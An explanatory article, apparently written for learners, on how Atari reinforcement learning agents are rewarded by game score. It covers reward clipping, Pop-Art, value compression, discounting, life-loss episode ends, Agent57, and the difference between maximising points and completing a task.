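# Game score as the only objective in Atari reinforcement learning

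## What is an Atari agent asked to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical rating of its results. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested such programs on games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The rating nearly always comes from the game's own score, and raising it is often the program's only goal.

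Space Invaders is a typical case. The player slides a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen and fires at rows of aliens, which march from side to side and creep downwards while dropping bombs. Each hit earns points, with more for aliens in the back rows. The game ends when the player runs out of lives or the aliens land.

### Agent, reward and return

The *agent* is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives an *observation*, here an image of the screen, and picks an *action*, such as "move left and fire". The game then advances, and the agent receives the next image and a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions from what it observes. "Stay under the nearest alien and keep firing" would be a crude policy for Space Invaders. A trained agent's policy is usually a neural network that takes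 in images and outputs actions. It may give each action a probability, so the same screen can lead to different moves. An *episode* is one run from a reset to an end, which in the simplest case is one whole game.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and there are two ways of taking it. For an episode of $T$ steps with rewards $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T$, the undiscounted return counts every reward in full:

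$$G = r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots + r_T$$

The discounted return shrinks each reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

$$G_\gamma = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward counts for about 37% as much as one of the same size received 100 steps earlier. Training usually uses the discounted sum of rewards, while evaluation uses the undiscounted sum, and this difference can change what an agent learns.

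### From cartridge to learning problem

In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented the software that most of this research uses. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs the original game code on Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that imitates the console's hardware). The emulator produces 60 frames a second in real time, but at full speed it reached 6,000 on computers of the time. At that speed, an agent could play a hundred days' worth of games in one day if its own calculations took no time.

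Each observation is one frame, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in up to 128 colours. The joystick has nine positions, from three on each of its two axes, and its one button is either up or down, so there are 18 actions. The cannon in Space Invaders only moves sideways, so that game needs only six of them. ALE lists a minimal set of actions for every game, but Bellemare and colleagues did not use these sets in their own tests. Their agents acted on every fifth frame, 12 times a second. Most later agents also receive several recent frames at once, because a single frame cannot show which way the aliens are moving.

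A layer on top of the emulator, which Bellemare and colleagues call the game-handling layer, identifies the score and detects the end of the game. It needs separate code for each game, which is one possible source of faults. An episode begins on the first frame after a reset and runs until the game ends or a preset number of frames has passed. A few games need that limit. In Tennis, for example, an agent could make an episode last forever by never serving.

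The interface has changed little since. In the current version, each action returns an image, a reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and some further data (*AtariBench*, 2026). One flag shows that the episode ended within the game, and the other that something outside the game, such as a time limit, cut it off.

### Why the rewards add up to the score

ALE defines the reward game by game, typically as the difference in score between one frame and the next. When an agent acts only on every fourth or fifth frame, it gets the sum of the differences in between. Suppose that a game of Space Invaders stands at 40 points and the agent takes four more steps:

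| Step | Score before | Score after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 4 | 55 | 75 | 20 |

The rewards sum to 35, which is the final score of 75 minus the starting score of 40. This holds for any sequence, because every score in between enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$(45-40) + (45-45) + (55-45) + (75-55) = 75 - 40$$

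The score in Space Invaders starts at zero, so the undiscounted return of a whole game is its final score. A policy that maximises the expected undiscounted return therefore maximises the expected final score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) treat undiscounted return and final score as the same quantity and name it the primary measure of an agent's performance.

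With discounting, the return no longer equals the score. If $\gamma = 0.9$ (lower than in practice, but easy to follow), the discounted return is 5 + 0 + 8.1 + 14.58 = 27.68. If the agent had shot the 20-point alien first and the 5-point alien last, the discounted return would have been about 31.7, while the undiscounted return would still have been 35.

Both sums count only points. When a bomb destroys the cannon, the score does not drop and the reward is zero. Losing the cannon affects the return only by bringing closer the moment when the agent can no longer score. The game's story is about saving the Earth from the invaders, but the formula has no term for that either.

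### Why researchers took the score

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from a numerical reward, and a game's score provides one without anyone having to design it or grade the play by hand. In Space Invaders the score rises with every hit, so the agent soon gets some sign of which moves were worth making. In other games, rewards take much longer to arrive. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) points to Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent may need hundreds of actions before the first positive reward, and to Skiing, where the whole reward comes at the end of the run.

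Bellemare and colleagues stressed that Atari games are an independent test. A researcher who invents both the test and the method can unintentionally shape one to suit the other. Commercial game makers of the 1970s and 1980s produced over 500 games in many genres to entertain people, and had no stake in anyone's learning algorithm. The argument is good for the games but slightly weaker for the reward, because ALE's programmers still decide, game by game, how to convert a change in score into a number for the agent.

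In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) describe an agent that learned from the video image, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the set of possible actions, "just as a human player would." The agent gets no rules or description of the game. A human player, however, starts out knowing more. A child who picks up Space Invaders has seen the picture on the box and knows that bombs are bad. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, acknowledge that people quickly play Breakout well because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall.

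The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues shows most clearly how a number can replace instructions. The network takes in the last four frames and estimates, for each action, the discounted return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep trying other actions, it also acts at random, on every step at first and later on one step in ten. It stores its experiences, and training uses them to move each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation. A shot that hits an alien thus raises the estimate for firing from that position, and after many repetitions the estimates also rise for the moves that led there.

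### From ALE to Agent57

Bellemare's group described the first agents on ALE in 2012, with a journal version in 2013. These agents relied on hand-designed features of the screen and beat simple baselines, such as random button-pressing, in 40 of 55 games. DQN learned from pixels instead. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues ran it on seven games with the same settings, and it beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human on three. On Space Invaders it played far below the human's level, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The 2015 version covered 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis report that it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in over half of them, and *Learning to Play* counts 29 in which it did better than people. The news agency AP opened its story on the 2015 version by saying that artificial intelligence had mastered Space Invaders.

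The remaining games had rare or late rewards. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to exceed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. It trains a family of 32 policies, some of which earn a large bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations while others earn none, and a controller learns which policy scores the most points in each game. The controller still selected policies by game score, but the score was no longer the only reward in training. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing, which is about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) greatly reduced the number of frames needed. Its agent, MEME, scored about 41,000 points on the game Alien after 200 million frames, compared with about 3,100 for Agent57 after a billion.

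### The human-normalised score

Raw scores do not compare across games, since a good result is 21 in Pong and hundreds of thousands in other games. Researchers therefore place each score on a scale where random play is 0 and a human reference player is 1:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

For Space Invaders, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues list 148 points for random play, 1,668.7 for the average human and 48,680.86 for Agent57. Agent57's normalised score is therefore (48,680.86 − 148) / (1,668.7 − 148), or about 31.9, which papers usually write as a percentage (about 3,190%). On Skiing, where scores are negative, the same calculation gives 101%. Agent57 beats the human there by 134 points, and the reported spread of its results is 608. Both games count equally towards the claim that Agent57 scores above the average human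 on all 57 games.

Averages of this measure can also mislead. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind agent, has a higher mean than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%), although it does no better than random play on Venture. For this reason, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also report a capped mean, which counts any score over 100% as 100%. Agent57's capped mean is 100% and MuZero's is 89.9%. They also acknowledge that the human baseline may underestimate what people can do. A score of 3,190% means that Agent57 collects far more points than one particular reference figure, but it doesn't measure how far either is from the best possible score.

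### What Atari is for in 2025 and 2026

Atari has become a standard test for reinforcement learning agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, presents it as the step between toy problems on a grid and real robots. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) call ALE the primary and most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. They have a stake in that claim, since JAXtari is a rebuilt set of Atari games, fast enough for an agent to train on 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. But new work on the platform does keep appearing, and researchers have shifted from asking whether an agent can beat a person to asking how it gets its points and what it needs to get them.

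The Atari 100K test, as *STORI* (2025) describes it, judges agents after only 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. *STORI* itself adds controlled kinds of randomness to games such as Breakout and Boxing. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on 15 of their rebuilt games with PPO, a common learning method, and then altered the games' appearance or rules. Scores fell in most cases, even where the change made the game easier. On several games, changing only the graphics was enough to make agents that learn from pixels fail. A high score in the original game can therefore depend on details that a human player would hardly notice. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that ALE is "far from being solved". Their agents each had 10 million steps of training, a tiny fraction of what Agent57 used, so the result does not settle how a stronger agent would cope.

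Researchers still use Space Invaders. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) evolves policies for the game on the current version of ALE, holding each action for four frames, and then adds randomness to test whether the best policies keep their scores. *AtariBench* tests vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 20 Atari games. These models start with a written prompt and any information about Atari from their training data, and the emulator pauses while they generate their next moves.

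## Is the agent trained on the same objective that it is judged by?

Atari agents are usually not trained on the same objective that they are judged by. Researchers judge an agent by the raw score of a whole game, but they trained DQN and most agents that followed it in the 2010s on rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1, discounted later rewards, and treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode. These changes were meant to make learning easier, but each can also alter which way of playing counts as best.

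The four steps in the earlier Space Invaders example earned rewards of 5, 0, 10 and 20, for a total of 35 points. Clipping turns these into 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, and a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the sum to about 2.95. If a bomb destroys the cannon on the next step, the training episode ends there, even though the player has cannons left and can still score. After these changes, the agent is trained on something close to a count of hits. An agent that shot only two aliens in those four steps, at 20 points each, would have a higher score of 40 points but a lower clipped return of 2.

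### Why DQN clipped its rewards

Clipping replaces a reward $r$ with

$$r_{\text{clip}} = \max(-1, \min(1, r))$$

so 20 becomes 1, −5 becomes −1 and 0 stays 0. Atari scores change by whole numbers, so only the sign of the change survives.

DQN used the same training settings for every game, although scores differ greatly in scale between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. The step size, which sets how far each correction moves the network's weights, has to suit both. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that corrections to a network's lower layers grow with the square of the reward scale, so doubling all rewards makes these corrections four times as large. In the paper's measurements on 57 games, the typical size of the corrections varied between games by a factor of more than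 a million without clipping, and any single step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others. Clipping reduced the factor to just under ten thousand.

The first ALE agents divided every reward in a game by the size of the first non-zero reward they met, according to Machado and colleagues. Dividing by a fixed positive number doesn't change which policy has the higher return. But the method relies on the first reward being typical. If a game's first reward is 10 and its largest is 1,600, the agent still has to handle a scaled reward of 160.

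### Ghosts, pellets and bowling pins

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player clears a maze of pellets while being chased by four ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts edible for a short time. The first one eaten is worth 200 points and the next three are worth 400, 800 and 1,600, for a total of 3,000. Clipping reduces each of these rewards to 1, so all four ghosts together are worth the same as four ordinary pellets. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the value of a pellet as 25 points, but the usual figure is 10, so in the real score the four ghosts are worth either 120 or 300 pellets. The discrepancy doesn't affect a clipped agent, since 10 and 25 both become 1.

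Van Hasselt's group trained three versions of Double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects a tendency to overestimate values. One learned from clipped rewards, one from unclipped rewards, and one from unclipped rewards with Pop-Art, the group's own method. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same problem with a simplified game of Bowling that consists of a single throw. If the reward is the number of pins hit, clipping makes any throw that hits at least one pin as good as a strike. Clipping seems to have had a worse effect in the full game. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) tested Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, and their own extension, Rainbow-IQN.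 They report that in Bowling the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares.

One explanation is that in Bowling, the best human play, ten strikes in a row, earns a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1. Knocking down the pins one by one earns many small rewards, each of which also counts as 1. How much clipped reward an agent loses by bowling a strike depends on when the game adds the points, since ALE gives a reward only when the score changes. The figures 300 and 1 therefore indicate the direction of the effect better than its size.

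The Bowling scores that Pohlen and colleagues list fit this account. Rainbow averaged 30.0, slightly less than random play at 35.2, and the average human scored 161. Their agent, Ape-X DQfD, learned from unclipped rewards and scored 216.3. The gap can't be attributed to clipping alone, because Ape-X DQfD also learned from recordings of an expert player and used a higher discount factor.

### Pop-Art

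The name is short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". A target is the number towards which training moves an estimate. Pop-Art keeps a running mean $\mu$ and a running standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets, and trains the network on a normalised version of each target $Y$:

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Multiplying the network's output by $\sigma$ and adding $\mu$ gives the estimate in points again. This creates a difficulty, because whenever $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes, the same output suddenly stands for a different number of points. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer of the network at the same moment. If that layer has weights $w$ and an offset $b$, their new values are

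$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\, w \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose that $\mu$ is 0, $\sigma$ is 10 and the network outputs 2 for some move, which means 20 points. Then the agent eats a valuable ghost, and $\mu$ jumps to 50 and $\sigma$ to 100. Without the adjustment, the output of 2 would now mean 250 points. The adjustment changes the output to −0.3, which still means 20 points because −0.3 × 100 + 50 = 20.

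Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this adjustment in a small experiment outside Atari. They trained a network to read binary numbers up to 1,023, but one in every thousand examples was 65,535. With normalisation alone, each large number spoiled the network's estimates for the small ones. With the adjustment added, the network learned the small numbers much better.

Pop-Art leaves the rewards unchanged. Multiplying all estimates by a positive number and adding a constant does not affect which action has the highest estimate, so policies are still ranked by discounted return in points. Across the 57 games, typical correction sizes also varied by a factor of less than a hundred with Pop-Art, a narrower range than with clipping.

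### Why clipping often works anyway

Restoring the true rewards did not consistently improve scores. Double DQN with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped version on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was 0.4 percentage points in its favour and the mean difference was 34, so a few games account for most of the gain. Frostbite went from less than half the human reference score to nearly all of it, and scores on Centipede and Gopher rose sharply, but those on Video Pinball and Star Gunner fell substantially.

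Many Atari games give frequent rewards of similar size, and in these games an agent that scores more often usually ends with more points. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 changes nothing in Pong, where no reward falls outside that range. Van Hasselt and colleagues call counting rewards "a good heuristic in Atari", but object that it builds knowledge about these games into a method that is supposed to be general.

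In Time Pilot, the clipped agent even outscored the Pop-Art agent. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, as a good human player might, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer, more uniform play earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt's group attributes the result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which kept both agents from considering anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Although the Pop-Art agent was trained on unclipped rewards, it could not take the later effects of its strategy into account.

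### Compressing values instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues leave the rewards alone and shrink the values that the network has to learn. They use the function

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z| + 1} - 1\right) + 0.01\,z$$

which behaves much like a square root but also works for negative numbers. It turns 25 into about 4.3 and 1,600 into about 55. A ghost worth 64 times as much as a pellet is thus still worth about 13 times as much after compression. Clipping would have made them equal.

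The network learns compressed values $Q$, and its target for an action is

$$h\left(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}\left(\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\right)\right)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ runs over the actions available there. Training takes the best estimate for the next situation, undoes the compression with the inverse function $h^{-1}$, applies the discount factor, adds the reward in points, and compresses the result. This is the *transformed Bellman update*, named after the equation that defines the value of a situation as the reward plus the discounted value of the next one. The addition happens in points, so a large reward keeps its full weight against small ones.

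Pohlen's group proved that compression doesn't change which policy is best if the game is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The guarantee doesn't hold when chance is involved, because the average of compressed values differs from the compressed average. Suppose one move always brings 100 points, and another brings 220 points or nothing with equal probability. The gamble is worth more on average, at 110 points. After compression, the certain 100 becomes about 10.05, while the 220 becomes about 16.07, so the gamble averages about 8.03. An agent trained on the compressed values would take the safe move and score less in the long run.

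The original ALE is deterministic, but Machado and colleagues added an option called sticky actions, which makes the emulator randomly repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. They recommend it because an agent can otherwise get a high score by memorising one good sequence of moves. For games with chance, Pohlen's group could prove that the updates settle on a single answer only when the discount factor is below about 0.02, whereas their agent used 0.999. Even below 0.02, that answer may not match the best policy.

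The case for compression is therefore mainly experimental. In a test on six games, Pohlen's group found that their agent did much worse when they removed the compression or replaced it with Pop-Art. The comparison with Pop-Art is not neutral, since the agent learned from expert games. As the group points out, its training data contained very large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's statistics had time to adapt.

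*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) describes compression as the dominant way of learning from unclipped Atari rewards by 2021. Agent57 also uses it. Dann and Thangarajah found that compression and Pop-Art both handle differences in scale between games, but have trouble when rewards grow sharply within one game. They tested this with Ponglantis, a game that starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about a thousand times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. The Pop-Art agent made no real progress beyond Pong, probably because the first large rewards from Atlantis raised $\sigma$ so much that the rewards from Pong almost vanished. The agent with compressed values got some way into Atlantis. When Dann and Thangarajah doubled the reward in Pong with each point scored, both agents essentially failed.

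Clipping is less prone to this problem because it keeps the agent's training rewards the same size when the game's rewards grow, which may be another reason for its good record. Video Pinball, where Pop-Art did worse than clipping, has a bonus multiplier that grows until the player loses the ball.

Dann and Thangarajah's solution, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into parts that all lie between −1 and 1 and carry weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 11 becomes 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which the weights turn back into 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. The network learns a separate return for each part, and the agent uses their weighted sum to choose an action. If the agent could store an exact value for every situation, this would give the same result as learning from the raw rewards, as long as no reward exceeded a maximum fixed in advance. Spectral DQN got much further than the other two agents in both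 altered games. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both in three and lost to one of them in one.

### How far ahead a reward counts

Even an agent with unclipped rewards usually trains on a discounted sum. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, give four frames as the typical interval between actions, which makes 15 decisions a second. A reward loses half its weight after $n$ steps, where $\gamma^n = 1/2$, so

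$$n = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln \gamma}$$

Small differences in the discount factor make large differences in time:

| Discount factor | Steps until the weight halves | The same in playing time | Weight of a reward one minute ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 4.6 seconds | 0.01% |
| 0.997 | 231 | 15 seconds | 6.7% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 46 seconds | 41% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 7.7 minutes | 91% |

Most Atari agents up to 2018 used a discount factor of 0.99. With that setting, a move that loses 10 points now and gains 1,000 points a minute later has a negative value.

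In Skiing, where the whole reward comes at the end of the run, discounting can give a slower run a higher return than a faster one. The reward is negative and proportional to the time taken, including five seconds for each missed gate. If the reward is −1 per second, a 30-second run without missed gates scores −30 and a 60-second one scores −60, so the faster run is better. The final reward comes after 450 steps in the fast run and 900 in the slow one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted returns at the start are therefore about −0.33 for the fast run and −0.007 for the slow one. The slow run has the higher return because discounting shrinks the penalty faster than the extra time increases it. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the returns are about −28.7 and −54.8, and the fast run is better again.

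Results on Skiing agree with this arithmetic. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent, beat the human reference score on that game with a discount factor of 0.9999. But the same setting made R2D2 very unstable across the full set of games and lowered its scores.

### Why discounted training can raise the undiscounted score

Machado and colleagues report that agents judged by undiscounted score generally do better when they train on discounted return, even though a discount factor of 1 would match the test. They add that discounting discourages agents from postponing their scoring. Without it, shooting an alien now is worth the same as shooting it in a minute, so the objective does not favour shooting now.

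A discount factor closer to 1 also requires the network to estimate values more precisely. Suppose the only upcoming reward is 100 points, 50 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the situation is worth 60.5 points now and 61.1 one step closer to the reward, so wasting a step loses about 0.6 points. With a factor of 0.999, the values are 95.1 and 95.2, and wasting a step loses only about 0.1. The agent picks the right move only if the network's errors are smaller than these differences.

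Bellemare and colleagues call the difference in value between the best and second-best actions the *action gap*, and note that in Atari games a single action has little effect. They widened the gap by lowering the estimates for inferior actions during training. Like clipping, this changes the values the network learns, but in theory it leaves the goal unchanged, because they proved that the best policy remains the best as long as the agent can represent its values exactly. One version, advantage learning, did significantly better than DQN on 37 of 60 games and worse on one.

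A high discount factor can also make training collapse. Successive screens look alike, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1 their values are nearly equal. Correcting the estimate for one screen therefore tends to shift the estimate for the next, which is part of the target, and the errors can compound. Pohlen and colleagues added a penalty for corrections that change the estimate for the next screen, which let them train with $\gamma = 0.999$. When they removed the penalty, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance then collapsed.

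Finally, a long horizon includes many more uncertain future rewards, so returns vary more from one episode to the next and the agent needs more experience to average out the luck. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give this as the reason Agent57 needed so many frames to learn Skiing. A discount factor below 1 is a compromise that gives the agent a goal that differs slightly from the score but is easier to learn.

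### How Agent57 picks a discount factor

Each of Agent57's 32 policies has its own discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own exploration bonus, so the agent does not need one compromise for all games. Policies with large bonuses have shorter horizons than those that mostly collect points.

The controller picks one policy for each episode and afterwards records the undiscounted game score, without any bonus. It is a *bandit* algorithm, which learns which option is best by trying them repeatedly. It favours policies with high scores over the last 160 episodes, but gives extra credit to those it has seldom tried recently. While the agent is collecting experience, the controller picks at random half the time, in case a neglected policy has improved. For evaluation, a separate version uses the last 3,600 episodes and picks at random only one time in a hundred.

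Each policy therefore trains on a discounted objective, while the controller uses the undiscounted score to choose which policy plays. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that its choices varied considerably between games. On Skiing, it soon settled on a high discount factor. On Hero, it generally chose a large bonus and a low discount factor throughout training. On Gravitar and Beam Rider, it began with exploratory policies and short horizons, then moved to longer horizons and smaller bonuses.

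The group also gave R2D2 a controller that chose only among discount factors, to separate the effect of the discount factor from that of the bonus. With this controller, R2D2 beat the human reference on 54 games, up from 52.

### When losing a life ends the episode

A bomb that hits the cannon in Space Invaders doesn't lower the score, but DQN's training still discouraged the hit by treating it as the end of the episode. The training target for an episode's last step is the reward alone, because there is no next situation to estimate.

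Suppose the agent expects a discounted return of 8 from its current position, and that after a hit it would wait 30 steps for a new cannon and then expect 8 again. If the episode continues after the hit, its expected return falls to $0.99^{30} \times 8$, or about 5.9, a loss of 2.1. If the hit ends the episode, its expected return falls to 0, a loss of 8. The agent therefore learns to avoid bombs much more strongly when a hit ends the episode, even though no reward is negative.

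The first case leaves out that losing a cannon also brings the end of the game closer. But if the game would otherwise last another minute, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the effect on the agent's return to almost nothing. Ending the episode when a life is lost restores a penalty that discounting mostly removes. Machado and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, noting that agents often have difficulty learning what losing a life means if training episodes end only with the game.

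Ending the training episode whenever a life is lost can make an agent too cautious. In the real game, a player with lives to spare may do well to sacrifice one for a large bonus, but an agent trained this way would treat the lost life as the end of the game. Pohlen and colleagues describe such agents as risk-averse. The method also assumes that the agent can expect to gain points by playing on. If it expects to lose points, the value of zero assigned to losing a life is better than the value of continuing, so the same rule would teach it to die quickly.

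Evidence on the size of the life signal's effect is weak. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow without the signal and normalised its scores against the human world record. Its median score fell to 2.61%, from 4.20% for the original version, a drop almost as large as Rainbow's entire advantage over DQN when both train under the same rules. But the new training also used sticky actions and made all 18 joystick actions available in every game, so the life signal may account for only part of the drop. By contrast, Machado's group cites a finding that ending episodes at each lost life can harm an agent's performance.

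Both groups recommend ending training episodes only when the game is over, partly on the principle that a general agent should not need to be told which games have lives and when it has lost one. Toromanoff's group also describes a practical drawback. In many games the player must press a particular button, usually "fire", to continue after losing a life. An agent that has not learned this can sit idle for a long time and fill its stored experience with useless steps.

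Pohlen's group had a different reason for letting training episodes continue after the agent lost a life. Their expert player had kept playing after losing lives, and the agent's episodes had to match the recordings.

The table compares DQN with three later agents. From 2018, some agents went back to raw rewards and longer horizons, but their training objectives still differed from the score.

| Agent | Training objective | Evaluation objective |
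|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Clipped rewards, discounted at 0.99, until the loss of a life | Raw score of a game, with up to 5 minutes of play |
| Ape-X DQfD (2018) | Raw rewards, discounted at 0.999 and learned through compressed values, until game over or 50,000 steps; also imitation of an expert | Raw score of a game |
| Rainbow-IQN (2019) | Clipped and discounted rewards, until game over | Raw score of a game, compared with the human world record |
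| Agent57 (2020) | Raw rewards plus a bonus for unfamiliar situations, discounted at 0.99 to 0.9999 depending on the policy and learned through compressed values | Raw score of a game, without the bonus |

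## How does maximising points differ from completing a task?

A task such as crossing a finish line is over once the agent has done it, while an agent that maximises points can nearly always improve its result by scoring again. The two goals often call for the same moves, since most games give points for progress. They differ when an agent can keep scoring without getting any further, or when finishing would stop it from scoring more. Whether finishing or continuing to score then earns the higher return depends on the points each gives, how far ahead the training objective counts rewards, and when the researchers end the game.

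### Two kinds of goal

A points maximiser looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards,

$$\max_\pi \; E\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $E$ is the average over chance events and $T$ is the step at which the episode ends. If good play can postpone the end and points keep coming, the sum has no upper limit. The objective is then *open-ended*, meaning that no achievement completes it and more always counts as better.

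A task with a *completion condition* has a set of goal states, such as all positions beyond the finish line, and it is over when the agent enters one of them. The simplest version maximises the probability of getting there. Another version gives each step a positive cost $c_t$ and minimises the expected total:

$$\min_\pi \; E\left[\,c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_\tau\,\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the step on which the agent reaches the goal. Mathematicians call this a stochastic shortest-path problem. If every step costs 1, the total cost is the time taken, and a policy that never reaches the goal has an infinite cost.

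Rewards can express either maximising points or completing a task. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, its expected undiscounted return is the probability of finishing. With a reward of −1 per step, the expected return is the negative of the expected number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't require an open-ended objective, and Atari agents have one only in games where the score is open-ended.

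A game can also end without the player having completed anything. Space Invaders ends when the player runs out of cannons. Clearing all the aliens might look like completion, but it just brings on the next wave.

The philosopher Bernard Suits drew a similar distinction in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a book about what games are. A closed game, in his terms, ends when a player achieves its goal, such as crossing a finish line or checkmating a king. An open game has no such goal, and its players make moves that keep the game going. Two children trying to keep a balloon in the air are playing an open game. Space Invaders is only partly an open game. Nothing the player achieves will end it, but the players of an open game help each other to continue, while the aliens' bombs push the game towards its end. The score also ranks one unfinished game above another, which keeping a balloon in the air doesn't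 require.

*Satisficing*, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough, lies between maximising and completing. Suppose an agent's goal is to reach 1,000 points, and all scores from 1,000 upwards count the same. A cautious policy always ends with 1,200 points, while a risky one ends with either 5,000 or 200, with equal probability. A maximiser would choose the risky policy for its higher average of 2,600 points, while a satisficer would choose the cautious one because it always reaches the target and the risky one does so only half the time. Training towards such a target still involves some maximising, because a success rate of 99.9% is better than one of 99%. But once the agent has 1,000 points, further play makes no difference to the objective.

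### What ends an Atari game

Atari games end under different conditions, so maximising the score is a different kind of task in each. The records in this table are human world records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected in July 2019. For Pong and Skiing, they worked out the game score from a record in another form.

| What ends the game | Example | Human record |
|---|---|---|
| A points target | Pong, when either side has 21 points | 21 |
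| A finish line | Skiing, at the bottom of the course | −3,272 |
| A clock | Freeway, after a little over two minutes | 38 |
| Only the player's failure, but the points run out | Breakout, after two walls of bricks | 864 |
| Only the player's failure | Atlantis | 10,604,840 |
| Only the player's failure | Asteroids | 10,506,650 |

In Pong, the reward is 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, so the best possible return is 21, from a 21–0 win. Maximising the score is still a different goal from winning, because a policy that loses some games can have a higher average return than one that wins them all. A policy that wins every game 21–19 has a return of 2. One that wins six games in ten by 21–0 and loses the rest 19–21 has an average return of 0.6 × 21 − 0.4 × 2 = 11.8.

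Skiing comes closest to a shortest-path problem. The player can't collect anything on the way down. The score is negative and counts hundredths of a second, so the record corresponds to a run of about 33 seconds. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point for each crossing. A car that hits the chicken only knocks it back, and the game lasts the same time however the agent plays.

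The maximum score in Breakout is 864 points, because the game has two walls of bricks worth 432 points each. In ALE, clearing the second wall doesn't end the game, which continues until the player loses the last ball. An agent with 864 points can keep the ball bouncing around an empty screen until a time limit stops it, or drop the ball, and its score will be the same.

Atlantis and Asteroids are the open-ended cases. In Atlantis, the player defends a city against attacking ships, and in Asteroids, the player steers a ship and shoots drifting rocks. New enemies or rocks keep arriving until the player loses the city or the last ship, so only the number of digits on the counter limits the score of a player who doesn't fail.

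### Loop or finish?

Suppose that an agent can choose between two ways of playing. It can circle in a loop that pays 1 point every 10 steps, or it can head for a finish line 100 steps away, which pays 50 points and ends the episode. With discounting, the two options are worth

$$\text{loop} = \gamma^{10} + \gamma^{20} + \gamma^{30} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1 - \gamma^{10}} \qquad \text{finish} = 50\,\gamma^{100}$$

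The higher value changes sides more than once as the discount factor rises:

| Discount factor | Value of looping forever | Value of finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.3 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 18.3 | Finish |
| 0.997 | 32.8 | 37.0 | Finish |
| 0.999 | 99 | 45 | Loop |

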